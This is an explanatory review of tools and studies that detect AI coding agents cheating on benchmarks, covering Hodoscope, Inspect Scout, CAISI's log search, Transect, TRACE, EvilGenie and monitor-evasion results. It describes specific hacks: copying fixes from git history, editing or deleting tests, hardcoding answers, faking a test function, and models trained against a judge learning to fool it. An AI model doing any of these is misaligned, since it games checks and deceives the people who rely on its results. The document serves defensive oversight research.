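The *ImpossibleBench* test is hard to accept as blind, although Zhong and colleagues describe these tests that way. Two of them had helped design the benchmark and already knew how GPT-5 cheated on it. They had also used harmless actions from it to adjust the summaries. The Commit0 test is better evidence of discovery, because nobody had previously reported that flaw.

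Each investigation took less than 10 minutes of reading, but the only readers were the people who built the tool. Someone new to it might need longer to understand the map or recognize a suspicious cluster.

### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues also measured how far down the ranked list a person would have to read to reach the first clear case of misbehavior. They ran each test ten times on random halves of the data, then repeated the tests with parts of the method removed or replaced. The table gives the average position of the first case:

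| Method | Commit0 | *ImpossibleBench* | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Density within the group only, no comparison | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Distance only, no density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method | 4 | 20 | 87 |

Hodoscope cut the amount of reading by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on ImpossibleBench, compared with random order. In all three tests, the text a person would read before reaching the first case was less than 5 percent of the length of one average transcript.

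The results without a comparison weaken the case for the tool's central idea. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, leaving out the other groups made almost no difference because the cheating formed a dense cluster that was easy to find, though on Commit0 the first 20 actions included an average of 5.6 cases with the comparison and 3.7 without it. The comparison clearly helped only on *ImpossibleBench*, and even there the position without it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 72.

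Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, but they didn't require a strong model, since GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, worked about as well as GPT-5.2. HDBSCAN did worse even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its settings. They used it to look for actions that didn't fit the other groups' clusters, which finds one-off oddities as readily as a group's repeated habits.

Random reading also did fairly well because the misbehavior was common. It made up about 17 percent of the target group's actions on Commit0, 3 percent on SWE-bench and 1 percent on ImpossibleBench. At 17 percent, a person reading at random should find a case after about six actions. These tests don't show how much Hodoscope would help with behavior that occurs once in 100,000 actions.

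The figures also depend on what Zhong and colleagues counted as a case. They used simple text patterns to detect edits to test files on *ImpossibleBench* and commands that read the version history on the other two benchmarks. Special-casing a test didn't count, so a person might have found real misbehavior sooner than the figures suggest. But on SWE-bench, any use of `git log` or `git show` counted, even if the agent copied nothing. The results therefore come from flaws that a program could confirm by matching text, and subtler ones may be harder to find.

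The measure also assumes that the person recognizes a case on sight, and Opus failed to recognize just such an action. It counts positions only within the group already known to misbehave. Someone who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect might start with the top action for each, and so read as many as 15 actions instead of one, which is still very little reading.

### Giving the discoveries to a reviewer

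Once people have identified a bad pattern, they can describe it to an AI reviewer. Zhong and colleagues tried this with four OpenAI models that read full sessions from *ImpossibleBench* and scored them for cheating. The basic prompt already included instructions to look for cheating, distrust the agent's explanations, and count any change to the tests as cheating. The longer prompt added six examples the researchers had picked from Hodoscope's clusters in less than 10 minutes.

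The table gives each reviewer's AUC and its recall at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. AUC is the chance that the reviewer scores a random cheating session above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reviewer | AUC, basic prompt | AUC, with examples | Recall, basic prompt (%) | Recall, with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
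| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0 | 58.0 |

The examples helped the two weaker models, although GPT-4o-mini still caught nothing at that false-positive rate. The examples made GPT-5.4-mini much worse. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it focused too much on the patterns in the examples and relied less on its own judgment, even though the prompt included two warnings that the list was incomplete.

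The choice of examples may also have contributed. One shows an agent broadening a check for mock objects, which are stand-ins used in testing. Out of context, this looks like an ordinary code change, so it could have made the reviewer suspicious of legitimate edits. The experiment didn't test other examples or vary their number, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Opus improved immediately when it was given a description of the version-history exploit, which it had missed, whereas GPT-5.4-mini could already recognize most of the cheating without help. It is therefore worth testing the effect of adding examples to a strong reviewer's prompt before using them, even when every example is real.

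### Choosing what to compare

Hodoscope needs at least two groups, and the behavior has to be more common in one of them. If every model on Commit0 had spent 17 percent of its actions searching the history, the gap would have been close to zero and the cluster would not have turned red. People could still have found the behavior by looking at dense areas, but they would have had to distinguish it from ordinary activities such as reading files and running tests.

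A team can compare a newer model with an older one, which may not use the same tricks. This is less useful if the older model already had the same behavior, or if both models learned it from similar training. Comparing one model's behavior under different conditions, as the *ImpossibleBench* test did, avoids some of these problems. A team with only one model could also compare that model's passing sessions with its failing ones, though none of the three tests did this.

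Most differences between models are probably harmless. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 27,803 sessions from 80 models and 50 scaffolds. After accounting for the task and the scaffold, it found stable patterns of behavior that came from the underlying model. For example, one model may search a codebase more before editing, while another runs the tests more often. Hodoscope would color both habits red, and a person would have to review and dismiss them. Zhong and colleagues don't report precision or recall because the tool only suggests what to read. It is therefore unclear how much time people would spend on harmless clusters when nothing is wrong.

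Rare behavior is harder to find this way, because one action among 4,000 adds almost nothing to a group's density and may not form a visible cluster, however serious it is. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* also warns that comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences. Its alternative is to have an AI agent write new prompts to search for differences and check them. That can work while the models can still be run, but it can't find a rare event in old transcripts.

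Hodoscope can also miss behavior that depends on several actions. In the telecom task, the download and the much later conversion might each look innocent in their summaries, and the map would not connect the two actions. The person would have to open the session and trace where the file came from.

### Searching without a comparison group

Other tools group similar records without comparing one set of sessions with another. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that clusters individual steps of agents' sessions using embeddings of their text. To name each cluster, a model reads only a small sample of its steps, so the system can cover millions of steps with little compute. It can show what agents commonly do, but common behavior isn't necessarily suspicious. Dar also acknowledges that long blocks of code can distort the clusters. Hodoscope's summaries remove much of that detail, and without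 them the first case on SWE-bench came ten times later.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, which clusters whole sessions and has an AI agent search the clusters. Meerkat doesn't need a comparison group, but someone must describe in ordinary language what counts as a violation. The agent can then investigate a few suspicious sessions even if they are too rare to stand out on a density map. On Cybench, Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times the rate in earlier audits. On BountyBench, which tests agents on finding and fixing security flaws, it found an agent that passed by attacking a fake demonstration instead of the real program.

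Someone could evade methods that group sessions by similarity. Stein and colleagues added specially chosen text to the sessions of a misuse campaign, which scattered them across unrelated clusters. Meerkat's average precision, a measure of how well it ranked the harmful sessions, fell from 0.10 to 0.01. The attack required access to the embedding model. Hodoscope embeds summaries instead of the original text, and summarizing might remove the added words, but Zhong and colleagues did not test it against such an attack.

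People also have to decide what a finding means. Zhong and colleagues leave this judgment to people because, in their experience, AI monitors often accept an agent's sophisticated excuse for reward hacking. But people can disagree about the same evidence. Using Meerkat, Stein and colleagues found answers in the notes files of ForgeCode, then the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and accused its developers of planting them. According to Terminal-Bench, the agent wrote the notes itself. Stein and colleagues had only the parts of the files that appeared in the transcripts.

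## Turning a discovery into a tested check

Once people have recognized a pattern as cheating, a scanner can look for it in every later session. Copying a fix from a repository's version history is a good case for showing how to build one, because honest programmers use the same commands.

SWE-bench users reported this behavior in 2025, and CAISI then searched its own logs for it. In some sessions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 looked at commits (saved changes) made after the version it was given. In one, the model searched the commit history for a string related to the bug's tests and found a later commit that changed what those tests check. CAISI found no session in which the model saw the official fix. Someone has to decide whether sessions like these involve cheating before a scanner can count them.

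### Defining what counts

Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps: state the purpose, organize the transcripts, explore them, narrow the question, build the scanner, validate it, and use the results. Much of the exploring is already done once reviewers have first seen the behavior. Narrowing the question means replacing "did the agent cheat?" with signs that a scanner can find in the transcripts.

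A simple definition would be that the agent opened a commit later than the version it started from. This works on SWE-bench, where the official fix is a later commit. But on Commit0 the answer is in an earlier commit, so this definition would have missed MiniMax-M2.5's copying.

For both benchmarks, the behavior can be defined as using a solution found in the version history that the designers meant to withhold. The rubric then needs a line for each benchmark stating what the designers withheld. This scanner belongs only on tasks with a hidden answer, because in ordinary work nobody is usually withholding anything. If a colleague has already fixed the bug on another branch, the user would probably be glad that the agent found the fix.

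The rubric must also not flag legitimate uses of the history. Suppose a calendar program shows events near midnight on the wrong day. The agent runs `git blame`, which shows the last commit to change each line, and traces the bug to a cleanup commit from six months earlier that removed a time-zone setting. It opens that commit with `git show` and restores the setting. A good engineer might do the same, and doing so is legitimate even if the official fix restores the same line.

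Five invented sessions on this bug could serve as the rubric's examples:

| What the agent did | Correct label | Used `git log` or `git show` |
|---|---|---|
| Listed the commits on every branch, opened "Fix events near midnight" and made the same change | Copied | Yes |
| Traced the fault to the earlier cleanup and restored the setting | Legitimate | Yes |
| Opened a later commit that changed only the tests, then wrote its own fix | Exposed | Yes |
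| Ran `git diff` to check its own edits | Legitimate | No |
| Installed the program's newest release and copied the corrected function | Other | No |

The "exposed" label covers sessions like Opus 4's, in which the agent saw something it shouldn't have but there is no sign that it saw the fix. With the "other" label, the reviewer describes any unintended route to the answer that the rubric doesn't list. In SWE-bench Verified runs, CAISI found OpenAI's o3 using the route in the last row, which a scanner that checked only version history would have missed.

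Dubois and colleagues recommend defining every category and giving examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. They advise putting everything that affects a label in the rubric and using the prompt only to explain how to apply the rubric, so that people and the reviewer can label sessions from the same text. The judges in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* marked whether each verdict was a "tough call", which gives people a list of sessions that may expose an unclear rule.

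Zhong and colleagues' strongest reviewer got worse when they gave it examples from Hodoscope, so it is worth testing the rubric both with and without its examples.

### Text matching or a reviewer

Text matching takes little enough compute to run on every session, and it gives the same result each time. But a search for `git log` and `git show` would flag the first three sessions in the table, only one of which involved copying, and miss the fifth. It would also miss an agent that read the history through a Python library.

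It therefore makes sense to use a broad text search to pick out sessions that touched the history, and a reviewer to label them. The reviewer should also read some sessions that the search didn't pick out. Otherwise it can't use the "other" label for routes that don't involve the commands the search looks for. Dubois and colleagues suggest running different methods side by side and having a person read the cases where the results differ.

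They also recommend asking for an explanation and the relevant transcript lines along with the label, with the explanation first, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't there. For a "copied" label, the reviewer should cite two places: the tool output that showed the fix and the later edit that used it. A program can check the first citation by comparing the output with the official fix. The output must come before the edit, because an agent that looked at the fix only after finishing its own edit didn't copy it.

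A scanner may also fail in more basic ways, such as continuing the agent's task instead of grading it, or refusing to grade it. Models that score on a scale often cluster their answers around a few values, and they may be less reliable at counting than at answering yes or no. Stopping at the first suspicious message saves money, but the reviewer won't see whether the agent later used what it had found.

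### Running the check in Inspect Scout

Dubois and colleagues built their worked example in Inspect Scout, an open-source library that AISI developed with Meridian Labs, a maker of transcript-analysis software. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Scout*, describes a scanner as a short Python function that takes part of a transcript and returns a result. One ready-made function searches for a list of phrases, and another asks a model a question. The model's answer can be yes or no, a number, a category or a structured record.

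For the history check, a team would do roughly the following:

1. Load the transcripts and select the benchmark. Scout can read logs from several sources, including the coding agent Claude Code, so it also works on sessions outside benchmarks.
2. Choose which messages the scanner reads. This one needs all of them, because the commands are in the agent's messages and the fix appears in a tool's output.
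3. Enter the rubric and define the form of the answer. Scout numbers the messages, asks the model to cite them in its explanation, and tries again if the answer doesn't have the right form.
4. Run the scanner on 10 transcripts, read the results, and correct obvious mistakes before running it on more. Scout can reuse the answers it already has.
5. Label some transcripts by hand in Scout's viewer. Scout then compares these labels with the scanner's answers.

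By default, the function that custom scanners use to turn messages into text leaves out system messages. These may contain the task's rules, which a reviewer would need to check whether the agent broke them.

AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to unavailable tools. It lists none for copied fixes, so a team would have to write its own.

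### Testing on labeled sessions

Reading only the flagged sessions can show how many flags are wrong, but not how many cases the scanner missed. Suppose it runs on 2,000 sessions and labels 40 as copied. People read all 40 and agree with 32, so precision is 80 percent. They then read 100 random sessions from the other 1,960 and find one case. This suggests the scanner missed about 20 cases, which puts recall at 32/52, or 62 percent. But that estimate is based on one case, so the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 23 to 97 percent.

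When the behavior is rare, Dubois and colleagues suggest using a broader scanner to find likely cases, which can give a better estimate for the same amount of reading. Suppose 200 of the unflagged sessions contain a command that reads the history. If people read 100 of these and find five cases, the original scanner probably missed about ten among the 200. Recall is then about 76 percent, with an interval of roughly 63 to 86 percent. This estimate assumes that agents rarely copy from the history without such a command. Reading a small random sample of the remaining 1,760 sessions would test that assumption and might also reveal unanticipated behavior.

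The labeled set should include every category, passing and failing sessions, and cases where the reviewer was unsure. One careful person can check whether the fix appeared on the agent's screen, since that is a factual question. Labelers will sometimes disagree about whether the agent used the fix, so that judgment may need several people. Dubois and colleagues say that labelers should ideally not know the scanner's answers or the result the researchers expect.

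Finding enough real cases can be difficult. The SWE-bench maintainers publish the transcripts behind their leaderboard, which, according to CAISI, let community members assess how much the history loophole had affected the results. The same transcripts could provide positive examples for a scanner. A team could also create its own examples by running an agent on a repository that still contains the fix.

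In their own example, Dubois and colleagues classified refusals on cybersecurity tasks as none, partial, indirect or critical. On 400 labeled samples, their scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused, and 99.0 percent accuracy across the four categories. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with this result, so it is unclear which model achieved it. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, so a scanner for copied fixes may do much worse.

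They read the results and found that some agents gave up by claiming that the task was unsolvable. They added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner again on the same labeled set. That is a sensible way to improve a rubric, but a good score on sessions that helped shape the rubric is weaker evidence of how it will perform on new ones. It would be safer to set aside some labeled sessions for the final test only. The team should also repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewer model, because another model may apply the same rubric differently. It is still an open question how many labeled sessions are enough. Dubois and colleagues chose a quarter of their data.

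### CAISI's search for cheating

Hamin and Edelman describe a search of this kind through CAISI's old evaluation logs. They distinguish two types of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of information that reveals the answer, such as a fix in the version history. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring.

CAISI gave three reviewer models each transcript, the task's score and intended solution, and a benchmark-specific rubric with examples of what to flag and ignore. For each kind of cheating it found, a reviewer gave a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. A separate flag marked cheating that had led directly to a solution. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

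Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can discard a discovery that only one reviewer makes. If the reviewers give confidences of 8, 7 and 2, the average is 5.7 and the detection counts. If one reviewer recognizes a new trick and gives it a 10 while the other two give it a 1, the average is 4 and the detection doesn't count. A team looking for unanticipated behavior should therefore also read sessions where a single reviewer was confident. CAISI read cases where its reviewers disagreed, though mainly to find unclear rules in the rubric.

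The search covered Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and a third benchmark, CVE-Bench, in which the agent must exploit known software vulnerabilities. CAISI used a private version of CVE-Bench with some tasks of its own. CAISI found these successful cheats:

| Benchmark | Tasks | How the agent cheated | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
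| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a newer version of the code | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Removed checks or added special logic for the tests | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench | 15 | Caused the required effect without using the vulnerability | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

On SWE-bench Verified, five models tried each task once, so the seven cases come from about 2,490 sessions. A person reading at random would need to read about 350 sessions to find one. Cheating was more common on CVE-Bench because several models found the same loopholes in a few tasks. In one of these tasks, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request crafted to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding.

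Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in CAISI's flag-guessing results tried to guess the secret string on Cybench at least once, and none succeeded. On CVE-Bench, some models edited their own copy of the target's source code, presumably to weaken the real server. On SWE-bench Verified, agents edited tests that the grader later restored, and o3 tried to make the tests load a newer version of the code.

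People confirmed every successful cheat that CAISI reported, so the cases in the table are well supported. CAISI did not measure how many cheats the tool missed. It also did not report whether any of the cases first appeared under "other". Such a case would have been the best evidence that the reviewers could find something the rubric didn't name. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

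### What CAISI changed

CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much. For example, a reviewer might flag every internet search, and people can then work out which are legitimate and narrow the rubric. Starting with a strict rubric risks missing a whole type of behavior. CAISI also saved its human labels to test later versions.

The reviewers needed more context than the transcript contained. They had trouble telling whether an agent had passed, so CAISI gave them the score. They also flagged legitimate solutions as cheating, especially on security puzzles, and became much more reliable once they had the intended solution. In the history check, seeing the score could bias the verdict, so the reviewer could first decide whether the agent copied the fix, and see the score only when deciding whether copying it helped.

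Some of the apparent cheating broke no stated rule. CAISI had never told agents on CVE-Bench that they had to use the specified vulnerability, so GPT-4o's flood of data was not clearly forbidden. An existing rule was also too broad and seemed to ban downloading the target's source code, which a human researcher would often do. CAISI added the missing rule and narrowed the broad one, and its reviewers then raised fewer false alarms. Vague instructions to the agent can therefore cause false alarms that look like reviewer errors.

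CAISI also closed off some of the opportunities by deciding to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in cybersecurity tests to installing packages and visiting approved websites. The history loophole can be closed in a similar way by deleting the history before the agent starts. The scanner is still useful afterwards because the deletion may be incomplete, as it was when SWE-bench's maintainers believed they had removed the later history.

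If agents still break the rules, CAISI suggests discarding those runs or automatically scoring them as failures. It also wants benchmark designers to publish the intended settings. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it learned this only by reading their transcripts.

Many of these recommendations match those of Dubois and colleagues, but the two sources aren't independent. CAISI contributed several of its practices to their paper and advised the developers of Inspect Scout, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

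### Checking an interpretation with Transect

A scanner's verdict on a long session can be hard to check even when it cites evidence, because the meaning of an action may depend on what happened hours earlier. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, an open-source package built on Inspect Scout that shows a whole session on a timeline. *Transect* (2026) warns that AI judges can be wrong or misleading, so people need to inspect both the supporting passages and how the analysis produced its labels.

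In *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), the user writes a description of the task and a fixed list of activities with definitions. One set of scanners then extracts recorded facts, such as token use, messages from people, and the points where the agent's context was shortened. Another set uses AI models to label what the agent was doing. Transect's report shows both on the same timeline, and a person can trace any label back to the part of the transcript it came from. Transect also stores those models' settings and decisions, so another person can examine the result without running the models again.

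The package adds a "none of the above" label if the user's list doesn't have one. This label serves the same purpose as "other" in the history rubric. Without it, judges could agree on a label that doesn't fit, though a judge can still overlook a poor fit when the option is available.

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a session in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper. The session ran to about 13 million tokens and included 79 launches of sub-agents. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", which the researchers treat as weak evidence that the agent spent little time developing ideas. When they traced the two labels back to the transcript, they found the agent planning theoretical work on a method it had already proposed. Each output could also have only one main label, so the judge may have overlooked ideas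 that came up during other work.

The judge labeled each output five times, and all five labels matched for about 82 percent of the outputs. The timeline shades the places where the labels differed, so a person can see which ones need more care. Pilditch and colleagues point out that a judge can repeat the same mistake five times, and they haven't yet compared its labels with independent human labels.

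Transect can also trace files that one agent wrote and another later read. This would help if a sub-agent found the official fix in the history and saved it in a notes file for the main agent. In the test session, Transect found 922 such connections but could not determine the purpose of 558 of them. It also doesn't yet parse some shell commands, so it could miss a file passed on that way.

Two defaults make Transect less suitable for finding cheating. If a task has several attempts and the user doesn't choose one, Transect selects the earliest successful attempt, which leaves out failed attempts to cheat. The built-in activity scanner gives the judge only short message excerpts and tool names, so it might show that the agent used the command line but not that it ran `git show`. For the history check, a team would need to select all the attempts and add a scanner that reads the full commands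 and outputs.

### Comparing the tools

The published evidence for these tools is hard to compare because their developers tested different things. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) adds some support to Docent's explanation that time-outs caused GPT-5.1 Codex's low score. On tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex beat the older model by 7 points. This one case doesn't show how often Docent's explanations are right.

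| Tool | What the user specifies first | What comes out | Published validation | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docent | A question or a loose description of the behavior | Matching sessions, groups of similar findings, or a rubric | Case studies, but no general error rate | Transluce offers a public alpha |
| Hodoscope | At least two groups of sessions to compare | A map of actions and a ranked reading list | Three investigations; 6 to 23 times less reading than in random order | Its developers have released the software |
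| Inspect Scout | Text patterns, or a question or rubric for a model | A table of answers, with explanations and message references for model scanners | F1 of 0.998 for one refusal scanner; users must test their own | Open source |
| CAISI's tool | A rubric for each benchmark, with examples and intended solutions | Types of cheating, with confidence, reasons and message numbers | People confirmed each reported success; no miss rate | CAISI has described the design but not published the code with it |
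| Transect | Task context, activity definitions and judge models | A timeline linked to the transcript, and tables for analysis | Five repeated labels all matched for about 82 percent of outputs; no comparison with human labels | Open source |

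## How often AI reviewers catch reward hacking

The developers of most transcript-review tools haven't measured how many hacks their reviewers miss. This requires a set of sessions with known correct labels, which several groups have now built. Their results range from almost no errors to worse than chance, largely because their tests differ so much.

### Subtle hacks in invented sessions

TRACE, a benchmark from January 2026, contains 517 coding sessions, of which 249 are honest. To build it, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*) listed 54 kinds of reward hack, from deleting failing tests to padding code with comments so that it looks well documented. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic conversations between a user and a coding agent, with tool calls and simulated outputs. They told it to make each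 hack emerge gradually and be subtle enough that a reader would have to compare several turns to notice it. The honest sessions were also meant to take some effort to recognize as honest. Three software engineers checked the results and accepted about 81 percent.

The AI reviewers judged each session either alone or in a group of five or ten. GPT-5.2 did best, with a Detection Rate of 45 percent on single sessions and 63 percent in groups. The paper describes the 63 percent as the share of hacks detected, but it defines the Detection Rate as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for honest sessions. In a collection split almost evenly between the two, flipping a coin would score about 50 percent. Recall, the share of hacks actually caught, could be much lower than the Detection Rate. On single sessions, Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but missed most of the hacks.

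Opus 4.5 also improved the most from reviewing sessions in groups, by 34 points when it saw ten at once. Reviewers described the hacks more accurately when most sessions in the group contained no hack. Hodoscope's comparison of groups uses the same principle, but here an AI reviewer makes the comparison. Reviewing in groups should work less well if most sessions in a group contain the same hack.

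Deshpande and colleagues distinguish hacks visible in the code's structure, such as a rewritten test, from hacks that depend on the task's purpose. Suppose a user wants a payment program documented so that new staff can maintain it, and an automatic check requires a comment on every function. The agent writes "This function processes the data" forty times. Each comment is valid and the check passes, so a reviewer can recognize the hack only by asking whether the comments would help anyone.

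When the AI reviewers detected a hack, their descriptions matched the correct category fairly well for code tricks, with scores of 0.6 to 0.95 out of 1. For hacks that depended on meaning, the scores were 0 to 0.4. The human readers did well on both. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, whose examples of reward hacking were mostly code tricks, such as changing tests and hardcoding outputs. The labels for hacks that depended on meaning may also be less certain, since the engineers rejected more of those sessions.

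Reviewers made some mistakes repeatedly. They cleared sessions because the user had accepted the work or because the agent had been open about its shortcut. They also dismissed some hacks as poor engineering, which is sometimes reasonable.

### Judges, hidden tests and human review

AI judges did much better on real solutions with more obvious hacks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent could read and edit both the test script and the file of expected answers. It withheld up to ten more tests per problem. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions.

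The table gives the share of solutions in each category, for agents that used 2025 models:

| Behavior | Codex with GPT-5 (%) | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 (%) | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Changed the test files, clear problems | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Deleted the test files, clear problems | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Heuristic solution, clear problems | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
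| Hardcoded answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Heuristic solution, ambiguous problems | 11.1 | 22.2 | 0 |

A heuristic solution uses some general method but doesn't fully solve the problem. For example, it might solve small cases and return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions misaligned but don't count them as reward hacking. If they did, Claude Code's reward hacking rate on clear problems would rise from 2.1 to 22.8 percent. They also don't count Gemini's deletion of the test files, because its solution had already passed.

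The hidden tests did not reliably identify reward hacking. Of the fourteen solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise warns that this pattern isn't evidence of hacking by itself. Searching for this pattern would also have missed two of Claude Code's three hardcoded solutions to clear problems, because those failed even the visible tests.

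Checking for edited test files worked even less well. It flagged six solutions, all by Gemini and all correct, though the researchers counted one as a hack because Gemini had removed the time limit from the test script. The check found none of the hardcoded answers, since an agent can hardcode an answer without editing the tests.

The researchers then tested seven AI judges on the 308 solutions by Codex and Claude Code. On clear problems, GPT-5 caught every hack and wrongly flagged one solution. On ambiguous problems, it missed two hacks and wrongly flagged two solutions, though most of these four errors were debatable cases. Gabor and colleagues conclude that AI judges are highly effective when the problem is clear.

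That conclusion rests on very few hacks. The paper reports 12 real cases, but its rates for the two agents add up to 11, and only four of those were on clear problems. People read the solutions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that the judges, the automatic check and the spot checks all missed would count as honest. The judges also saw only the problem and the final solution, so the test doesn't measure how well they would find a hack in a long session.

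Gabor and colleagues compare GPT-5 as a reviewer on *EvilGenie* with the monitor that METR used in its evaluation of GPT-5, where the tasks were longer and more complex. Both missed 16.7 percent of hacks, but GPT-5 had a false-positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for METR's monitor.

### One loophole in 1,577 answers

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a larger test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The grader called a function named `run_tests()`, and the model could pass by defining its own version that checked nothing.

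Four AI judges scored 1,577 answers from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. Their prompt described how the grader worked and what reward hacking is in general, but didn't mention the loophole. The prompt also told them to judge what each answer did and not to trust its explanations.

| Judge | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.2 | 11.1 |
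| Qwen3 235B | 67.3 | 3.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 67.0 | 4.2 |

Kimi K2.5's result is good for a judge that didn't know the trick. But the test used single responses and only one kind of hack, and the researchers chose each judge's cutoff score using the same responses they used to measure its accuracy. Kimi might do somewhat worse on new responses, and much worse on whole sessions.

Judges also became less accurate when training rewarded a model for getting past them. Wong and colleagues penalized Qwen3-4B whenever the Qwen3 235B judge flagged its answer. In the three training runs they examined, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43 percent, and Kimi K2.5's dropped by 33 percent, although Qwen3-4B had never trained against Kimi K2.5. More of the hacks now included printed test results, or explanations after the code, that made the answer look legitimate. A judge's recall measured before such training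 may therefore be a poor estimate of its recall on the trained model.

### What happens when hacks are rare

Even if Kimi's error rates held on real sessions, most of its flags could be wrong. The share of flags that are real depends on how common hacks are:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of sessions that contain a hack, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate.

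If 1 percent of 10,000 sessions contained hacks, Kimi would catch about 87 of the 100 hacks. It would also wrongly flag 4.7 percent of the 9,900 sessions without hacks, or about 465. Only about one in six of the 552 flagged sessions would contain a hack.

| Sessions with hacks (%) | Real flags per 10,000 sessions | False flags | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,613 | 329 | 89 |
| 10 | 871 | 423 | 67 |
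| 1 | 87 | 465 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 470 | 2 |

Kimi's accuracy figures imply that about 37 percent of the answers in its test were hacks and that its precision there was 92 percent. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a similar rate on GSO, a coding benchmark, where about 30 percent of models' solutions were hacks. But Codex hardcoded answers to only 0.7 percent of *EvilGenie*'s clear problems, and CAISI found successful cheats in about 0.3 percent of sessions on SWE-bench Verified. If 1 percent of answers were hacks, Kimi's false-positive rate would have to fall from 4.7 to about 0.9 percent for half of its flags to be correct.

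### Adding a second check

A second reviewer could read only the 552 flagged sessions. If it had the same error rates as Kimi and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag about 76 of the 87 real hacks and 22 of the 465 false alarms. Precision would rise from 16 to 78 percent, while overall recall would fall from 87 to 76 percent.

Assuming that the two reviewers' errors are independent is optimistic, because reviewers often misjudge the same sessions. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first's false alarms, about 233 would remain. Even if it also confirmed every real hack, only 27 percent of the remaining flags would be real hacks.

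The TRACE results suggest that reviewers make many of the same mistakes. The three best models agreed on 90.9 percent of sessions, about as often as a single model agreed with itself across repeated runs. All three flagged 3.5 percent of the honest sessions. At that rate, requiring all three to agree would still leave about 350 false alarms among 9,900 honest sessions. The rate should be lower for ordinary work, since TRACE's honest sessions are unusually hard to recognize as honest.

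Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote, as the GSO detector does with GPT-5, has a similar limit.

A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses simple rules to flag suspicious sessions and then an AI judge to reject false alarms. The judge's prompt includes the warning "Most candidates are false positives" and an instruction not to confirm a flag without clear evidence. A second check could also use new evidence, for example by rerunning the original tests or comparing the agent's change with the official fix.

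Checking the flagged sessions can't find the 13 hacks that Kimi missed in this example. Those hacks would be spread over about 9,450 unflagged sessions, so a person reading unflagged sessions at random would find about one hack for every 730 sessions read.

### Why the published figures differ so widely

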